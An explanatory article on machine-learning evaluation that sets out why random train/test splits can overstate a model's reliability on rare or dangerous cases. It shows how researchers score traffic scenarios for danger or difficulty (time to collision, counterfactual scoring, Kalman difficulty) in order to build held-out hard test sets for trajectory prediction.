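# Train/test splits that hold out the hardest and most safety-critical cases

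## What does a train/test split measure, and what makes a case hard?

A train/test split divides a collection of examples into one part for training a machine learning model and another for testing it. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as an email with whether it was spam, or one second of traffic with where everyone in it went next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on the training examples come close to the right answers. A model can score well on those examples by memorising them, so developers judge it by its errors on the test examples, which they keep out of training.

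Most projects divide their data into three sets. Developers use the training set to fit the model, the validation set to make choices such as how large the model should be, when to stop training and which version to keep, and the test set to check the finished model. Validation and test examples have to stay separate because every choice a developer makes by looking at a set of examples fits the model slightly to the peculiarities of that set. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in its introductory machine-learning course, warns that both sets "wear out" as developers base more decisions on them, so a good score becomes weaker evidence of how the model will perform on new data. The lesson recommends collecting fresh examples when this happens. Developers also have to balance the sizes of the sets, since every test example is one fewer to train on. A common split is 70% training, 15% validation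 and 15% test data.

### The same-distribution assumption

The usual way to split a dataset is to shuffle all the examples and then divide them. This is a random split, which researchers on driving often call "uniform". Data usually arrives in some order, by date or by place, so dividing it without shuffling can leave the parts unlike each other. Google's *Overfitting*, another lesson from the same course, recommends shuffling for that reason.

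*Validation and Testing*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, states the assumption behind this procedure, which is that a single probability distribution, p(x, y), generates the training, validation and test examples as well as the data the model will receive in use. Here x is the input and y is the right answer. The distribution is, roughly, how often each kind of input turns up and which answers go with it. Nobody knows p for traffic or for email, but a random sample is enough to estimate averages under it.

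Given that assumption, a test score has an exact meaning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the two quantities involved. The empirical error is the average over the test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the model, n the number of test examples, and ℓ the metric that scores the error on one example. The expected error is the average over an endless supply of new examples from the same distribution:

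R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error under three conditions. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on it. The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them.

Suppose a model errs by 1 metre on 95 test examples and by 11 metres on the other 5. Its average error is 1.5 metres, which is a fair forecast for new data with the same mix. If the two kinds of example become equally common, the average rises to 6 metres, although the model hasn't changed. According to an introductory text from Princeton University, a model's predictions are valid only for data from the distribution on which it was fitted. A model may still do tolerably well on other data, but the test average doesn't guarantee it, so someone has to measure the error on that data.

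### Predicting where road users will go

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a crossing, and a cyclist ahead of it, near the kerb, is about to turn left across its lane. Whether the car should brake depends on where the cyclist will be in three or four seconds. Forecasting where road users will move, based on their recent movement and the map, is called trajectory prediction.

*Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's inputs as the recent positions, speeds and headings of the cyclist and everyone nearby, a detailed map of the lanes, and the state of the traffic lights. Some systems use raw camera and laser data instead. The model outputs a list of future positions. In the most widely used version of the task, described in *MotionLM* (2023), the model receives one second of movement and predicts the next eight. At ten positions a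 second, each predicted path has 80 points.

One second of a road user's past motion is not enough to determine the next eight seconds. A cyclist who drifts towards the middle of the lane may be starting a turn, or may only be steering round a parked van. A model that predicted only one path could predict the wrong one, or could produce a path between the two that no cyclist would ride. Models therefore predict several paths, each with a likelihood. *MotionLM* describes a task that calls for six paths per road user.

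That task comes with the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) describe in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. They gathered more than 100,000 recordings of 20 seconds each from six US cities and cut them into scenarios of about nine seconds. They chose the recordings by searching a far larger store of driving for interactions such as merges, lane changes, turns across oncoming traffic and close passes. In ordinary driving most vehicles go straight at a steady speed, which gives a model little to learn from, so they did not sample at random. Even a random split of this dataset therefore estimates the average error on traffic that Waymo picked for its interactions, and does not directly measure the error on an average drive.

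Four measures of error are common in this field, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A model predicts two paths for the cyclist, who turns left in the recording. The table gives the distance in metres between each predicted path and the cyclist's true position at four moments.

| Predicted path | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | Average (ADE) | Final (FDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 13 |
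| Left turn | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions along a path. The final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last moment. When a model predicts several paths, researchers usually score only the best one and call the results minADE and minFDE, so this model gets a minADE of 1.5 metres and a minFDE of 3 metres.

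The miss rate is the share of cases in which every predicted path ends too far from the road user's actual position. Shi and colleagues set the limit at 2 metres, so the cyclist counts as a miss because even the better path ends 3 metres away. Ettinger and colleagues use a stricter limit for slow road users and for the near future, and they treat sideways errors (the wrong lane) separately from errors along the road (the wrong speed).

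Collision rate instead compares a predicted path with the recorded paths of the other road users. The left-turn path is only 1 metre off after four seconds, but if that metre puts the cyclist where the car was at that moment, it counts as a collision, even though nobody crashed in the recording. The definition also varies between papers. In *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), it is the average number of other road users that a predicted path runs into. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), it is the share of cases in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of someone else's recorded path. Rates from the two papers therefore should not be compared directly.

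Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE, which scores only the best path, keeps improving as a model offers more paths, regardless of the likelihoods it assigns to them. This affects how to read their own comparison on vehicles in the standard test set. Assuming that each vehicle keeps its present velocity gave an average error of 11.0 metres over eight seconds, while a neural network with access to the map, the traffic lights and the interactions between road users got 1.34 metres. The network is clearly better, but the comparison favours it because it could offer six paths and the constant-velocity rule only one.

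Da, Isele and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Measuring What Matters*, that displacement errors measure accuracy after the fact and ignore how useful the forecast is to the car that relies on it. They want a predictor to cover every direction a neighbour might take. If the cyclist had ridden straight on, six nearly identical straight paths would have scored very well without warning the car that a turn was possible.

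### Rare, hard and safety-critical

People tend to use "edge case" to mean several things at once. A case is rare if few examples like it occur in the data. It is hard if prediction is difficult by some stated measure. It is safety-critical if an error could contribute to harm, as in a near miss between road users. These properties often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but any of them can occur alone.

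A combine harvester driving down an empty, straight road is a rare case, but its motion is very easy to predict and there is nobody nearby for it to hurt.

When a car reaches an empty crossroads without signalling, one second of its past motion gives little indication of whether it will turn left, turn right or go straight. This happens often and endangers no one, but a common measure of hardness would rate many such cases as hard. *UniTraj* (2024), a framework for training and testing prediction models on several datasets, uses "Kalman difficulty", the final error of a simple filter that roughly extends a road user's present motion. A sharp turn scores high on it whether or not anyone else is on the street.

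Conversely, a case can be easy to predict but safety-critical. Two cars travelling one second apart at a steady speed on a motorway are a common example, and extending their present motion predicts both of them well. But the short gap leaves hardly any room for error, and a forecast that misjudges the leading car's braking could lead to a crash.

A model can predict dangerous scenes as accurately as others by the usual measure and still have a higher collision rate on them. Stoler and colleagues gave each Waymo scenario a criticality score for how dangerous it was or could easily have become, and kept the top fifth for testing. MTR, the more accurate of the two models they tried, had a collision rate of 0.100 on those scenarios, more than double its rate of 0.044 on the validation set. Its final displacement error (FDE), the usual measure of accuracy, was 1.59 metres on both, so FDE alone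 would not have revealed the difference.

Rare scenarios are also not necessarily dangerous. Navarro and colleagues built one test set from scenarios with structurally unusual road maps, which turned out to be mostly long, straight corridors with few crossing points. Predicted paths ran into other road users slightly less often there than on the familiar roads. They built another test set from the 15% of scenarios with the highest safety scores. Of all the scenarios in either set, 9% belong to both, and two sets of that size picked at random would share about 8%. In this data, then, knowing that a road was unusual was almost no help in predicting danger. *UniTraj* claims only that rare kinds of movement can "sometimes" be the more safety-critical ones, which seems suitably cautious.

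The cyclist at the crossing is both hard and safety-critical. Whether the scene is also rare depends on the dataset. About 16% of Waymo's scenes contain a cyclist, though far fewer will contain one who cuts across a car's path.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution and the hard split

An example is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. The same recording can therefore be either, depending on the training set. A new recording of a cyclist turning across traffic is in-distribution if the training set contains many such scenes, but becomes out-of-distribution if we remove them all.

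Real data seldom has a clean border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scenarios, so researchers draw one. Stoler and colleagues divide the scenarios into an in-distribution set for training and validation and an out-of-distribution set for testing. Navarro and colleagues call the same two parts "seen" and "unseen". The word "unseen" can suggest too large a difference, because in both papers the unseen scenarios come from the same cities and recording programme as the rest. They differ in their mix of situations, which is a milder change than a new country or sensor would bring.

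A hard split is a train/test split that deliberately puts the hardest, rarest or most dangerous cases in the test set and keeps them out of training. To make one, a characterisation function gives each example a score, a group or a description, and a splitting function uses the results to divide the examples into training and test sets. Google advises against this in its lesson on dividing data, which says that a test set should not have different characteristics from the training set. Because the training and test data no longer share one distribution, the test score measures the average error on the chosen cases for a model trained without them, rather than estimating the average error in ordinary use. The validation set still comes from the same easier pool as the training data, so it provides the score for comparison, and the difference between the validation and test scores is the gap.

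## Why can a random split overstate reliability in edge cases?

A random split gives a sound estimate of a model's average error as long as all the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) write in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* that real data rarely meet this condition. Even when they do, the average can be a misleading guide to how a model handles near misses or record storms. It can hide a small group of cases with many failures, or the test set can contain too few rare cases to measure performance on them. When the condition fails, the training set may contain near-copies of the test examples, and the worst test cases may be no worse than those the model trained on. Each problem has its own remedy, and only the last problem requires holding out the hardest cases.

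### Averages hide small groups

Take a model that fails on 1% of ordinary cases, which make up 98% of the data, and on 30% of hard cases, which make up the other 2%. Its overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0158, or 1.58%.

That figure is correct, and a large random test set will come close to it. But the hard cases cause 38% of all failures, and the overall failure rate doesn't show that. The overall rate can also improve while the hard cases get worse. If a new version fails on 0.4% of ordinary cases but 50% of hard ones, its overall failure rate is 1.39%, and a developer who looks only at that number will prefer the new version.

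Errors in trajectory prediction can be just as uneven. One model in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) had an average displacement error of 0.374 metres, but 7.38 metres on the hardest 1% of samples. That 1% accounts for about a fifth of the average. However, the paper picks the hardest samples by the model's own errors, and any model looks bad on cases chosen that way. Knowing whether the failures share a feature that people could recognise in advance is more useful.

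In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a neural network to detect an enlarged heart, and it was right on 87% of the 22,281 test images. When they sorted the images by recorded characteristics, such as the patient's age or race and the direction of the X-ray, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. An algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups, using the network's predictions and features that a separate vision-language model extracted from each image. Accuracy in these groups ranged from 61% to 92%. Sensitivity, the share of enlarged hearts that the network detected, ranged from 10% to 98%.

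Accuracy is an average over sick and healthy people, so it hid some of the worst results. In one group of images, which typically showed support devices such as tubes, the network was right 91% of the time but detected only 15% of the enlarged hearts. Its accuracy was still high because fewer than a tenth of the images in that group showed an enlarged heart.

The method somewhat exaggerates the spread in performance between groups. The share of patients with an enlarged heart varied from 8% to 61% between groups, which changes accuracy even if the network's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group. The algorithm also used the network's predictions to form the groups, so it could group together images the network had classified as positive. Sensitivity in such a group is bound to be high, as it was in the group with 98% sensitivity.

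In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a group of 738 skin lesion images that a classifier got right only 5% of the time. Because the test set had 68,496 images, these errors lowered overall accuracy by just one percentage point. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were false alarms rather than missed cancers.

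Reporting results by group solves the averaging problem without a different split. For trajectory prediction, Hagenus and colleagues describe testing on slices of the test set, which researchers can choose by how dangerous the traffic is, by type of movement or by place. But each slice needs enough cases, and researchers have to know which slices to check. The recorded patient characteristics did not identify the worst groups in either medical study.

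### Rare cases may be missing altogether

A random 15% test set from 45,000 scenarios contains 6,750. If an event occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, the test set will contain 0.7 such events on average, and about half of random splits will have none in the test set. Failing on every such event would add only about 0.01 percentage points to a model's overall failure rate.

A hard split doesn't help much here because the whole dataset has only four or five examples of the event. Putting them all in the test set would leave none for training, and the test would still be tiny. The researchers would need a dataset of two million scenarios to expect 30 examples in a random 15% test set.

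Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that scarcity also makes dangerous events difficult to learn. Traffic varies in so many ways (weather, roads, the behaviour of everyone nearby) that even a very large set of driving data contains little information about any particular danger. They report that ordinary data often outnumbers safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. The problem grows as cars get safer, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

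Their mathematical argument concerns the small steps in which an algorithm adjusts a model. At each step, it takes a batch of n examples, calculates for each one the change to the model's numbers that would reduce the error, and averages these changes:

m = (1/n) · Σ Yᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the change calculated from example i. Liu and Feng compare m with a second estimate, m_B, which sets Yᵢ to zero for every example that isn't safety-critical. They assume that the changes from ordinary examples cancel out on average, so both estimates have the same expected value. They also assume that the individual changes are typically as large for ordinary examples as for safety-critical ones. It then follows that

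Var(m) ≥ (1/p) · Var(m_B)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much an estimate fluctuates between batches, and p is the share of safety-critical examples. If p is one in 10,000, the ordinary examples make the estimate at least 10,000 times as variable. The algorithm would need at least 10,000 times as many examples to get the same precision. The estimate is still right on average, but in any one batch the noise from ordinary traffic swamps what the few dangerous examples could teach.

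The assumption that ordinary examples cancel out fits Liu and Feng's example task, training simulated vehicles to create danger for a self-driving car. It fits trajectory prediction less well, since a model can learn a lot about how people drive from ordinary traffic. Liu and Feng say that the conditions serve mainly to simplify the theory, and that the variance still rises steeply with rarity if the ordinary contribution is only close to zero. Prediction models should therefore face the same general difficulty, but the exact factor shouldn't be applied to them.

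Scarcity also affects road testing. In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng estimate that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would have one fatal crash in about 100 million miles. Measuring its safety by ordinary driving would take hundreds of millions of miles.

The remedy is to find or create more hard cases. Researchers can search a much larger store of recordings, as Ettinger and colleagues did for the Waymo dataset, or simulate dangerous situations. They can also count near misses along with crashes. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, an article about research led by Liu, near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing. Training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test facility. Near misses are useful in training partly because they contain evasive manoeuvres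 that worked. In a test, they can replace crashes only to the extent that models that predict near misses well also predict crashes well, and researchers would have to check this.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Shuffling makes the training and test sets independent only if the examples are independent, and frames from the same near miss are not. If one near miss spans 90 frames and a developer shuffles frames individually, about 14 of them will land in a 15% test set and most of the rest in training. The test set then contains only one near miss, which the model has already trained on, but it appears to contain 14. This leakage can make rare events look more common and easier than they are.

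Rahman (2026), in *Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, measured the effect on brain scans from 40 people, half of whom showed early signs of Parkinson's disease. He cut the scans into several thousand flat images and trained several neural networks to tell the two groups apart. When he split the images at random, every network scored about 99% or higher. Keeping each person's images on the same side of the split lowered the scores to 58–67%, where guessing would get about 50%. With the random split, a network could learn to recognise a person's anatomy and reuse that person's diagnosis.

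The person-level split had only four people in its test set, so its scores are rough. When Rahman repeated the split with different people, the best network's score ranged from the high 50s to 81%. He picked the 81% split because it gave the highest score, so that figure doesn't estimate performance on new patients. But even 81% is far below 99%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

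Time series have the same problem when researchers cut them into overlapping windows. Two windows of length L that start s steps apart share (L − s)/L of their data. Nine-second traffic scenarios that start one second apart would share 89%. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports an experiment with sensor windows of 700 measurements. Under a random split, starting the windows 100 measurements apart instead of 2 lowered the precision score by a median of 0.256, on a scale from 0 to 1. Wider spacing also gives fewer windows, and part of the drop came from the smaller training set.

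Researchers can prevent this kind of leakage by assigning whole groups, such as all the data from one recording, patient or place, to one side of the split. They can still choose the groups at random. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) grouped their data by location in *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*. Their model predicts whether a vehicle will move left, move right or stay in its lane during the next one to three seconds. The data come from drones that filmed many vehicles at each site, so splitting the samples at random could have put the same vehicle, or the same moment of traffic, in both the training and test sets. The team trained the model on four locations from each of two datasets, one of straight motorways and one of entries and exits, and tested it on the remaining locations.

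At three seconds, the model had a macro F1 score of 0.887 on the straight roads and 0.853 at the entries and exits. Macro F1 accounts for both missed events and false alarms, and gives the three outcomes equal weight. The study had no random split for comparison, so it doesn't show how much leakage would have raised the scores. Splitting by place did not solve the averaging problem. Accuracy on the straight roads was 0.992 because most vehicles stayed in their lanes, but the F1 score for moves to the left was only 0.825.

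Keeping each recording in one set is not always enough, because cars drive down the same street many times. nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, keeps frames from the same sequence in the same set. Yet *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 80% of its validation and test samples were less than 5 metres from a training sample. When Lilja and colleagues separated the sets by place, some models that map the road from camera images lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) reports a similar gap for another mapping model on the original split, which scored 90.1 inside the area covered by training and 39.3 outside it. With a smaller map around the car, the score outside was 54.0, so the size of the loss depends on the task. Some newer work, including *MapLightning* (2026), uses Lilja and colleagues'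 split by default.

Scores might also be lower outside the training area simply because those places are harder. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied systems that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. They used the NAVSIM benchmark, where 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. To control for difficulty, they trained each system once on the original training set and once on a set separated by place, then compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on.

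The versions trained on the separated set scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100. A simple model without cameras or other sensors, which couldn't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. The system with the largest loss scored 6.9 points lower where one of the original training drives had passed the same spot, but only 0.7 points lower elsewhere. The share of scenes in which that system scored zero, for example because its path left the road, rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, so testing on familiar streets had hidden outright failures as well as small losses of quality.

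Poh and colleagues also discuss a contrary result from Löwens and colleagues, who removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in one system's score on a benchmark that includes artificially redrawn scenes. When Poh and colleagues removed the same city and tested two other systems on the recorded scenes, scores in Pittsburgh fell by about 11 points. They leave open whether memorising places also raises scores on redrawn scenes. Trajectory prediction models probably gain less from memorising a road's layout, since they usually receive the map as an input, but they could still memorise how people tend to drive there.

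The right grouping depends on what the test should show. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) distinguishes between comparing models on windows already recorded, on future recordings of the same people, and on new people. In a worked example with brain-wave recordings from 30 people, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives 97% accuracy when each person's data appear in both the training and test sets, and 71% when the test person is entirely new. The higher figure could be relevant to a device that its owner has already calibrated, although a fair test would use a later recording. Similarly, a taxi service that stays in one city may want to test on new drives through familiar streets, while one that plans to expand also needs to test on new streets.

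### The worst test cases are no worse than the training cases

Even when the training and test sets come from different recordings and places, both still contain similar extreme cases. For example, a dataset might contain cyclists who cut across a car's path with one to five seconds to spare. A random split will almost certainly put some of the closest encounters in the training set and others in the test set. The test can then measure how well a model predicts close encounters like those it trained on, but not how well it predicts encounters closer than any in the training data.

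More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. If each case has a 15% chance of going into the test set and otherwise goes into the training set, the most extreme case has a 15% chance of being in the test set, and the two most extreme cases have about a 2% chance of both being there. The expected number of test cases more extreme than anything in training is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, whether the dataset has a thousand cases or a billion. A larger dataset adds extreme cases to both sets, which can relieve a shortage of them, but the test is no better at measuring how a model handles something worse than its training data.

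In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that generates rainstorms could produce storms worse than any in its training data. They rejected a random split because it could have put similarly extreme storms in both the training and test sets. Instead, they drew a boundary based on how long a storm lasted and how hard it rained at its peak, and held out all 96 storm windows beyond it for testing, including Hurricane Harvey.

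Only withholding the extremes in this way tests a model on cases beyond its training data. But it also removes the examples from which the model could have learned most about extreme cases, so a developer might use a hard split to study how a model extrapolates and then train the final version on all the data. Because the withheld cases come from the existing record, the test can show how a model handles a storm worse than those it trained on, but not one worse than any ever measured.

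## How is a case judged to be hard or dangerous?

Researchers need a rule for ranking cases before they can hold out the hardest ones. In driving, they have ranked scenarios by how close the road users came to a crash, and by how badly a simple formula predicts their movement. In other fields, they often collect the examples that current models get wrong. A scene near the top of one ranking can be at the bottom of another. Every rule also depends on debatable choices, and most use information about what happened next, which a car on the road doesn't have.

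### Measuring how close a crash was

Recorded traffic contains very few crashes, so researchers estimate danger from the distances and speeds of road users who did not collide. The resulting quantities are surrogate safety measures, and accident researchers have used them since the 1970s. Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein (2022), in *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets*, define three that suit one car following another:

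- Time to collision (TTC) is the time until the cars would collide if neither changed its speed or direction. It equals the gap divided by the difference in speed.
- Time headway (THW) is the time the rear car needs, at its present speed, to reach the point where the front car is now. It equals the gap divided by the rear car's speed.
- The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the gentlest average braking that would prevent a collision. With speeds v₁ and v₂ and a gap Δx, it is (v₂ − v₁)² / (2Δx).

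These measures can disagree. If two cars drive one second apart at the same speed, their headway is short, but their time to collision is infinite and the required braking is zero. For paths that cross, researchers compare when the two road users would reach the crossing point. A cyclist who gets there half a second before a car has had a near miss.

In *SafeShift*, Stoler and colleagues calculate all of these measures for pairs of road users, and also record whether their paths overlapped and how unusual their joint movement was. For each road user alone, they measure speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), waiting time, the difference from the speed limit, the share of time spent following a lane, and how unusual the path was. The final score mixes danger with rarity, because unusual movement is rare but not necessarily dangerous. For example, a three-point turn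 on an empty street adds to a driver's score.

### From measurements to one score

Stoler and colleagues first make every measurement point the same way, so that a larger number means more danger. They use 1/TTC instead of TTC, for example. They then take the largest value that each measurement reaches during the scenario, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results. For road user i alone, and for the pair i and j, this gives

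IndScore(i) = Σₖ wₖ · maxₜ vₖ(i, t)

SocScore(i, j) = Σₖ uₖ · maxₜ vₖ(i, j, t)

where vₖ is the k-th measurement, t is time, and wₖ and uₖ are the weights. A road user's trajectory score is its individual score plus its pair scores with everyone else:

TrajScore(i) = IndScore(i) + Σ SocScore(i, j), summed over all j ≠ i

The score for the whole scene is a weighted sum of the trajectory scores, scaled by the number of road users N:

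SceneScore = (1/N) · Σᵢ aᵢ · TrajScore(i)

The weight aᵢ is smaller the further a road user stays from those whose movement the model must predict. Dividing by N stops a scene from scoring high just because it is crowded.

### If the driver had not braked

When a driver sees trouble early and brakes gently, the gap stays wide and these measurements show little sign of danger, even though the scene was safe only because the driver reacted. Stoler and colleagues therefore score each scene a second time, as if one road user had carried on without reacting.

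The method takes the road user's movement up to the moment when prediction begins, finds the lane it is following, and extends its path along that lane at constant speed, or in a straight line if it has no lane. Everyone else moves as in the recording. The method then recalculates the road user's trajectory score with the extended path, keeps the larger of the new and original scores, and repeats the process for the next road user. Keeping the larger score matters for a driver who swerved into danger, because that driver would have been safer carrying on and the extended path alone would understate the danger. Replacing only one path at a time matters when a car pulls out in front of another, because extending both paths would remove the manoeuvre that created the danger.

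In an invented example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) is 50 metres behind a car travelling at 5 metres per second, which will turn into a side street four seconds later. The driver behind immediately starts braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared. Stoler and colleagues take their weights from Glasmacher and colleagues, whose scoring rules are 1/THW, 2/TTC and DRAC/5, each capped at 2 points. The example uses these rules as illustrative weights, covers only the four seconds before the turn, and leaves out all other measurements.

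| Measurement | With braking | Points | Without braking | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time headway | 3.1 s | 0.32 | 0.67 s | 1.5 |
| Shortest time to collision | 5 s | 0.40 | 1 s | 2.0 |
| Largest deceleration needed | 1 m/s² | 0.20 | 5 m/s² | 1.0 |
| Pair score | | 0.92 | | 4.5 |

Without braking, the gap would shrink by 10 metres every second, reaching 10 metres when the front car turned off. The rear car's trajectory score is therefore 4.5, the larger of the two. The front car drove at constant speed anyway, so its score stays at 0.92. If both cars count equally, the scene score is (4.5 + 0.92)/2 = 2.7, almost three times the 0.92 from the recording alone.

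The example also shows a weakness in dividing by the number of road users. Adding ten parked cars that score zero would lower the scene score from 2.7 to 0.45, although the near miss would be just as dangerous.

### How much depends on the weights

The two cars that drive steadily one second apart have a pair score of 1.0, because their headway earns 1 point and the other measurements earn nothing. Judged by the recordings alone, steady following is therefore slightly more dangerous than the braking scene, which scored 0.92. But Glasmacher and colleagues' rules include an adjustable factor, normally 1, that multiplies the points for time to collision and required deceleration. Setting it to 2 reverses the order by raising the braking scene to 1.5 and leaving steady following at 1.0. With the counterfactual step, the braking scene ranks as more dangerous under either setting, so in this case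 the step matters more than the weighting.

Glasmacher and colleagues acknowledge that their scores "tend to be subjective". They gave a headway of one second a value of 1 and scaled everything else by how critical or interesting they considered it. To test the scores, they asked 24 people with a background in automated driving and automotive engineering to rate the interaction in 20 traffic situations from 0 to 10. The ratings for a single situation typically spanned 6.7 points. The calculated score still correlated better with the average rating than with most individual raters' ratings. It also correlated better with people's ratings than a count of the road users involved did, which had a correlation of 0.34.

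This gives some support for the weights, but the raters were judging interaction rather than danger. Their ratings differed most from the formula's scores for cars following each other and for conflicts further in the future. The braking example involves both. A stronger test would check whether places or drivers with high scores later have more crashes.

Errors in the data can also make a case look dangerous. Glasmacher and colleagues also calculated a "relevance" score, which combines interaction with unusual behaviour, and looked at the ten highest-scoring situations in a set of drone recordings from German intersections. Four of the ten came from faulty detections and collisions that never happened. One of the pedestrians ranked most unusual was actually a bird in flight. If two cars appear to overlap because the software drew their outlines badly, the gap is zero and the danger seems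 extreme. A hard split takes its test cases from the top of the ranking, so these errors can collect in the test set. The error rate could be quite different for Waymo's data, but someone should check the highest-scoring scenes before using them.

### Scoring other datasets

*SafeShift* was built around the format of the Waymo dataset. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) turned the method into a toolkit that also works on other driving data. A user writes a short program to convert a dataset into a common format, and can then choose the measurements, the scoring rule and the counterfactual behaviour separately. The toolkit also offers Kalman difficulty as a measurement.

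The new version caps extreme values when scoring, which helps with the problem of near-zero gaps. For instance, it caps required deceleration at 20 metres per second squared, a limit that under 5% of pairs reach. It also gives extra weight to interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and recalibrates the weights for each dataset from the values that occur there. Recalibration should make the ranking within a dataset more sensible, but it also means that a score of 10 may not indicate the same danger in two different datasets.

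Navarro, Duan and colleagues tested the counterfactual step on 5,000 scenarios from each of three datasets. They replaced one road user at a time, either the car that made the recording or someone who might conflict with it, and kept the replacement that raised the interaction score most, if the increase passed a threshold. In the Waymo data, the most harmful replacement was the recording car in 34.4% of scenarios and another road user in at least 36%. So in about 70% of scenarios or more, a single driver who failed to react would have made the scene noticeably more dangerous. Because this is so common in the data, a ranking has to use how much the score rises rather than whether it rises.

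The recording car was the most harmful replacement in only 19.7% of scenarios from nuPlan, another large driving dataset. The toolkit's developers suggest that lighter vehicle traffic may explain this. Scenario length may also contribute. The nuPlan scenarios last 6 seconds and the Waymo ones 9.1, so a car that doesn't react has less time to run into anything in nuPlan. Length can't be the whole explanation, because scenarios from the third dataset, Argoverse 2, last 11 seconds and the share there was 28.3%. The developers leave for later work the question of whether prediction models fail more often on scenes with this hidden danger.

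The ranking also depends on the point of view. *SafeShift* scores danger anywhere in the scene, whereas Navarro and colleagues re-score the same kind of scenario from the recording car's perspective in one of the *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* benchmarks. A near miss between two cyclists behind the car would count for much less in that benchmark.

### Difficulty for a simple predictor

Kalman difficulty is the prediction error of a simple motion filter and does not measure danger. The filter estimates position and velocity from a series of imprecise measurements. At each step, it predicts the next position, compares the prediction with the measurement, and corrects its estimate by part of the difference. Once the measurements stop, a simple linear filter predicts that the road user will continue straight ahead at roughly its last speed.

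Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021), in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, used the filter's error to rank examples because labelling them by hand was impractical. Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025), in *LongComp*, average it over three moments:

K = (d₂ + d₄ + d₆) / 3

where d₂, d₄ and d₆ are the errors in metres after two, four and six seconds.

If the braking car continues at 7 metres per second once the road is clear, a straight-line forecast at its original speed would be 4 metres too far ahead after two seconds, 16 after four and 32 after six, so K is about 17 metres. For a car that takes a sharp right turn at 5 metres per second, the errors are 14, 28 and 42 metres, and K is about 28. The table compares these two cases with the two cars that follow each other steadily.

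| Scene | Pair score, recording only | Pair score with counterfactual | Kalman difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early braking behind a slow car | 0.92 | 4.5 | 17 m |
| Steady following, one second apart | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 m |
| Right turn at an empty crossroads | 0 | 0 | 28 m |

The harmless turn ranks last by pair score but first by Kalman difficulty. Similarly, Makansi and colleagues' examples of challenging cases include a child crossing in front of a car, but also a car turning right down a street and another leaving a roundabout.

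The main advantage of Kalman difficulty is that it has no weights to choose. It does depend on the choice of moments and on measuring error in metres, which tends to give fast road users higher scores. A pedestrian who walks along the pavement at 1.5 metres per second and suddenly turns into the road has a K of 8.5 metres, less than a third of the figure for the car at the empty crossroads. If cars and pedestrians are ranked together, mostly cars will be at the top. The filter also has no map, so a bend in the road counts as difficult even though a model with a map can predict the turn.

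Cases that are hard for the Kalman filter are broadly also hard for modern models. Makansi and colleagues tested a neural network on recordings of pedestrians in crowded places. Its average final error was 0.32 metres overall and 0.87 metres on the 1% of cases with the highest Kalman difficulty. But the error was higher still, at 1.13 metres, on the top 2%, which includes that 1%, so the second-hardest 1% must have had an error of about 1.4 metres. On nuScenes, the error was larger on the top 1% than on the top 2%, as expected, at 1.02 metres and 0.88 metres.

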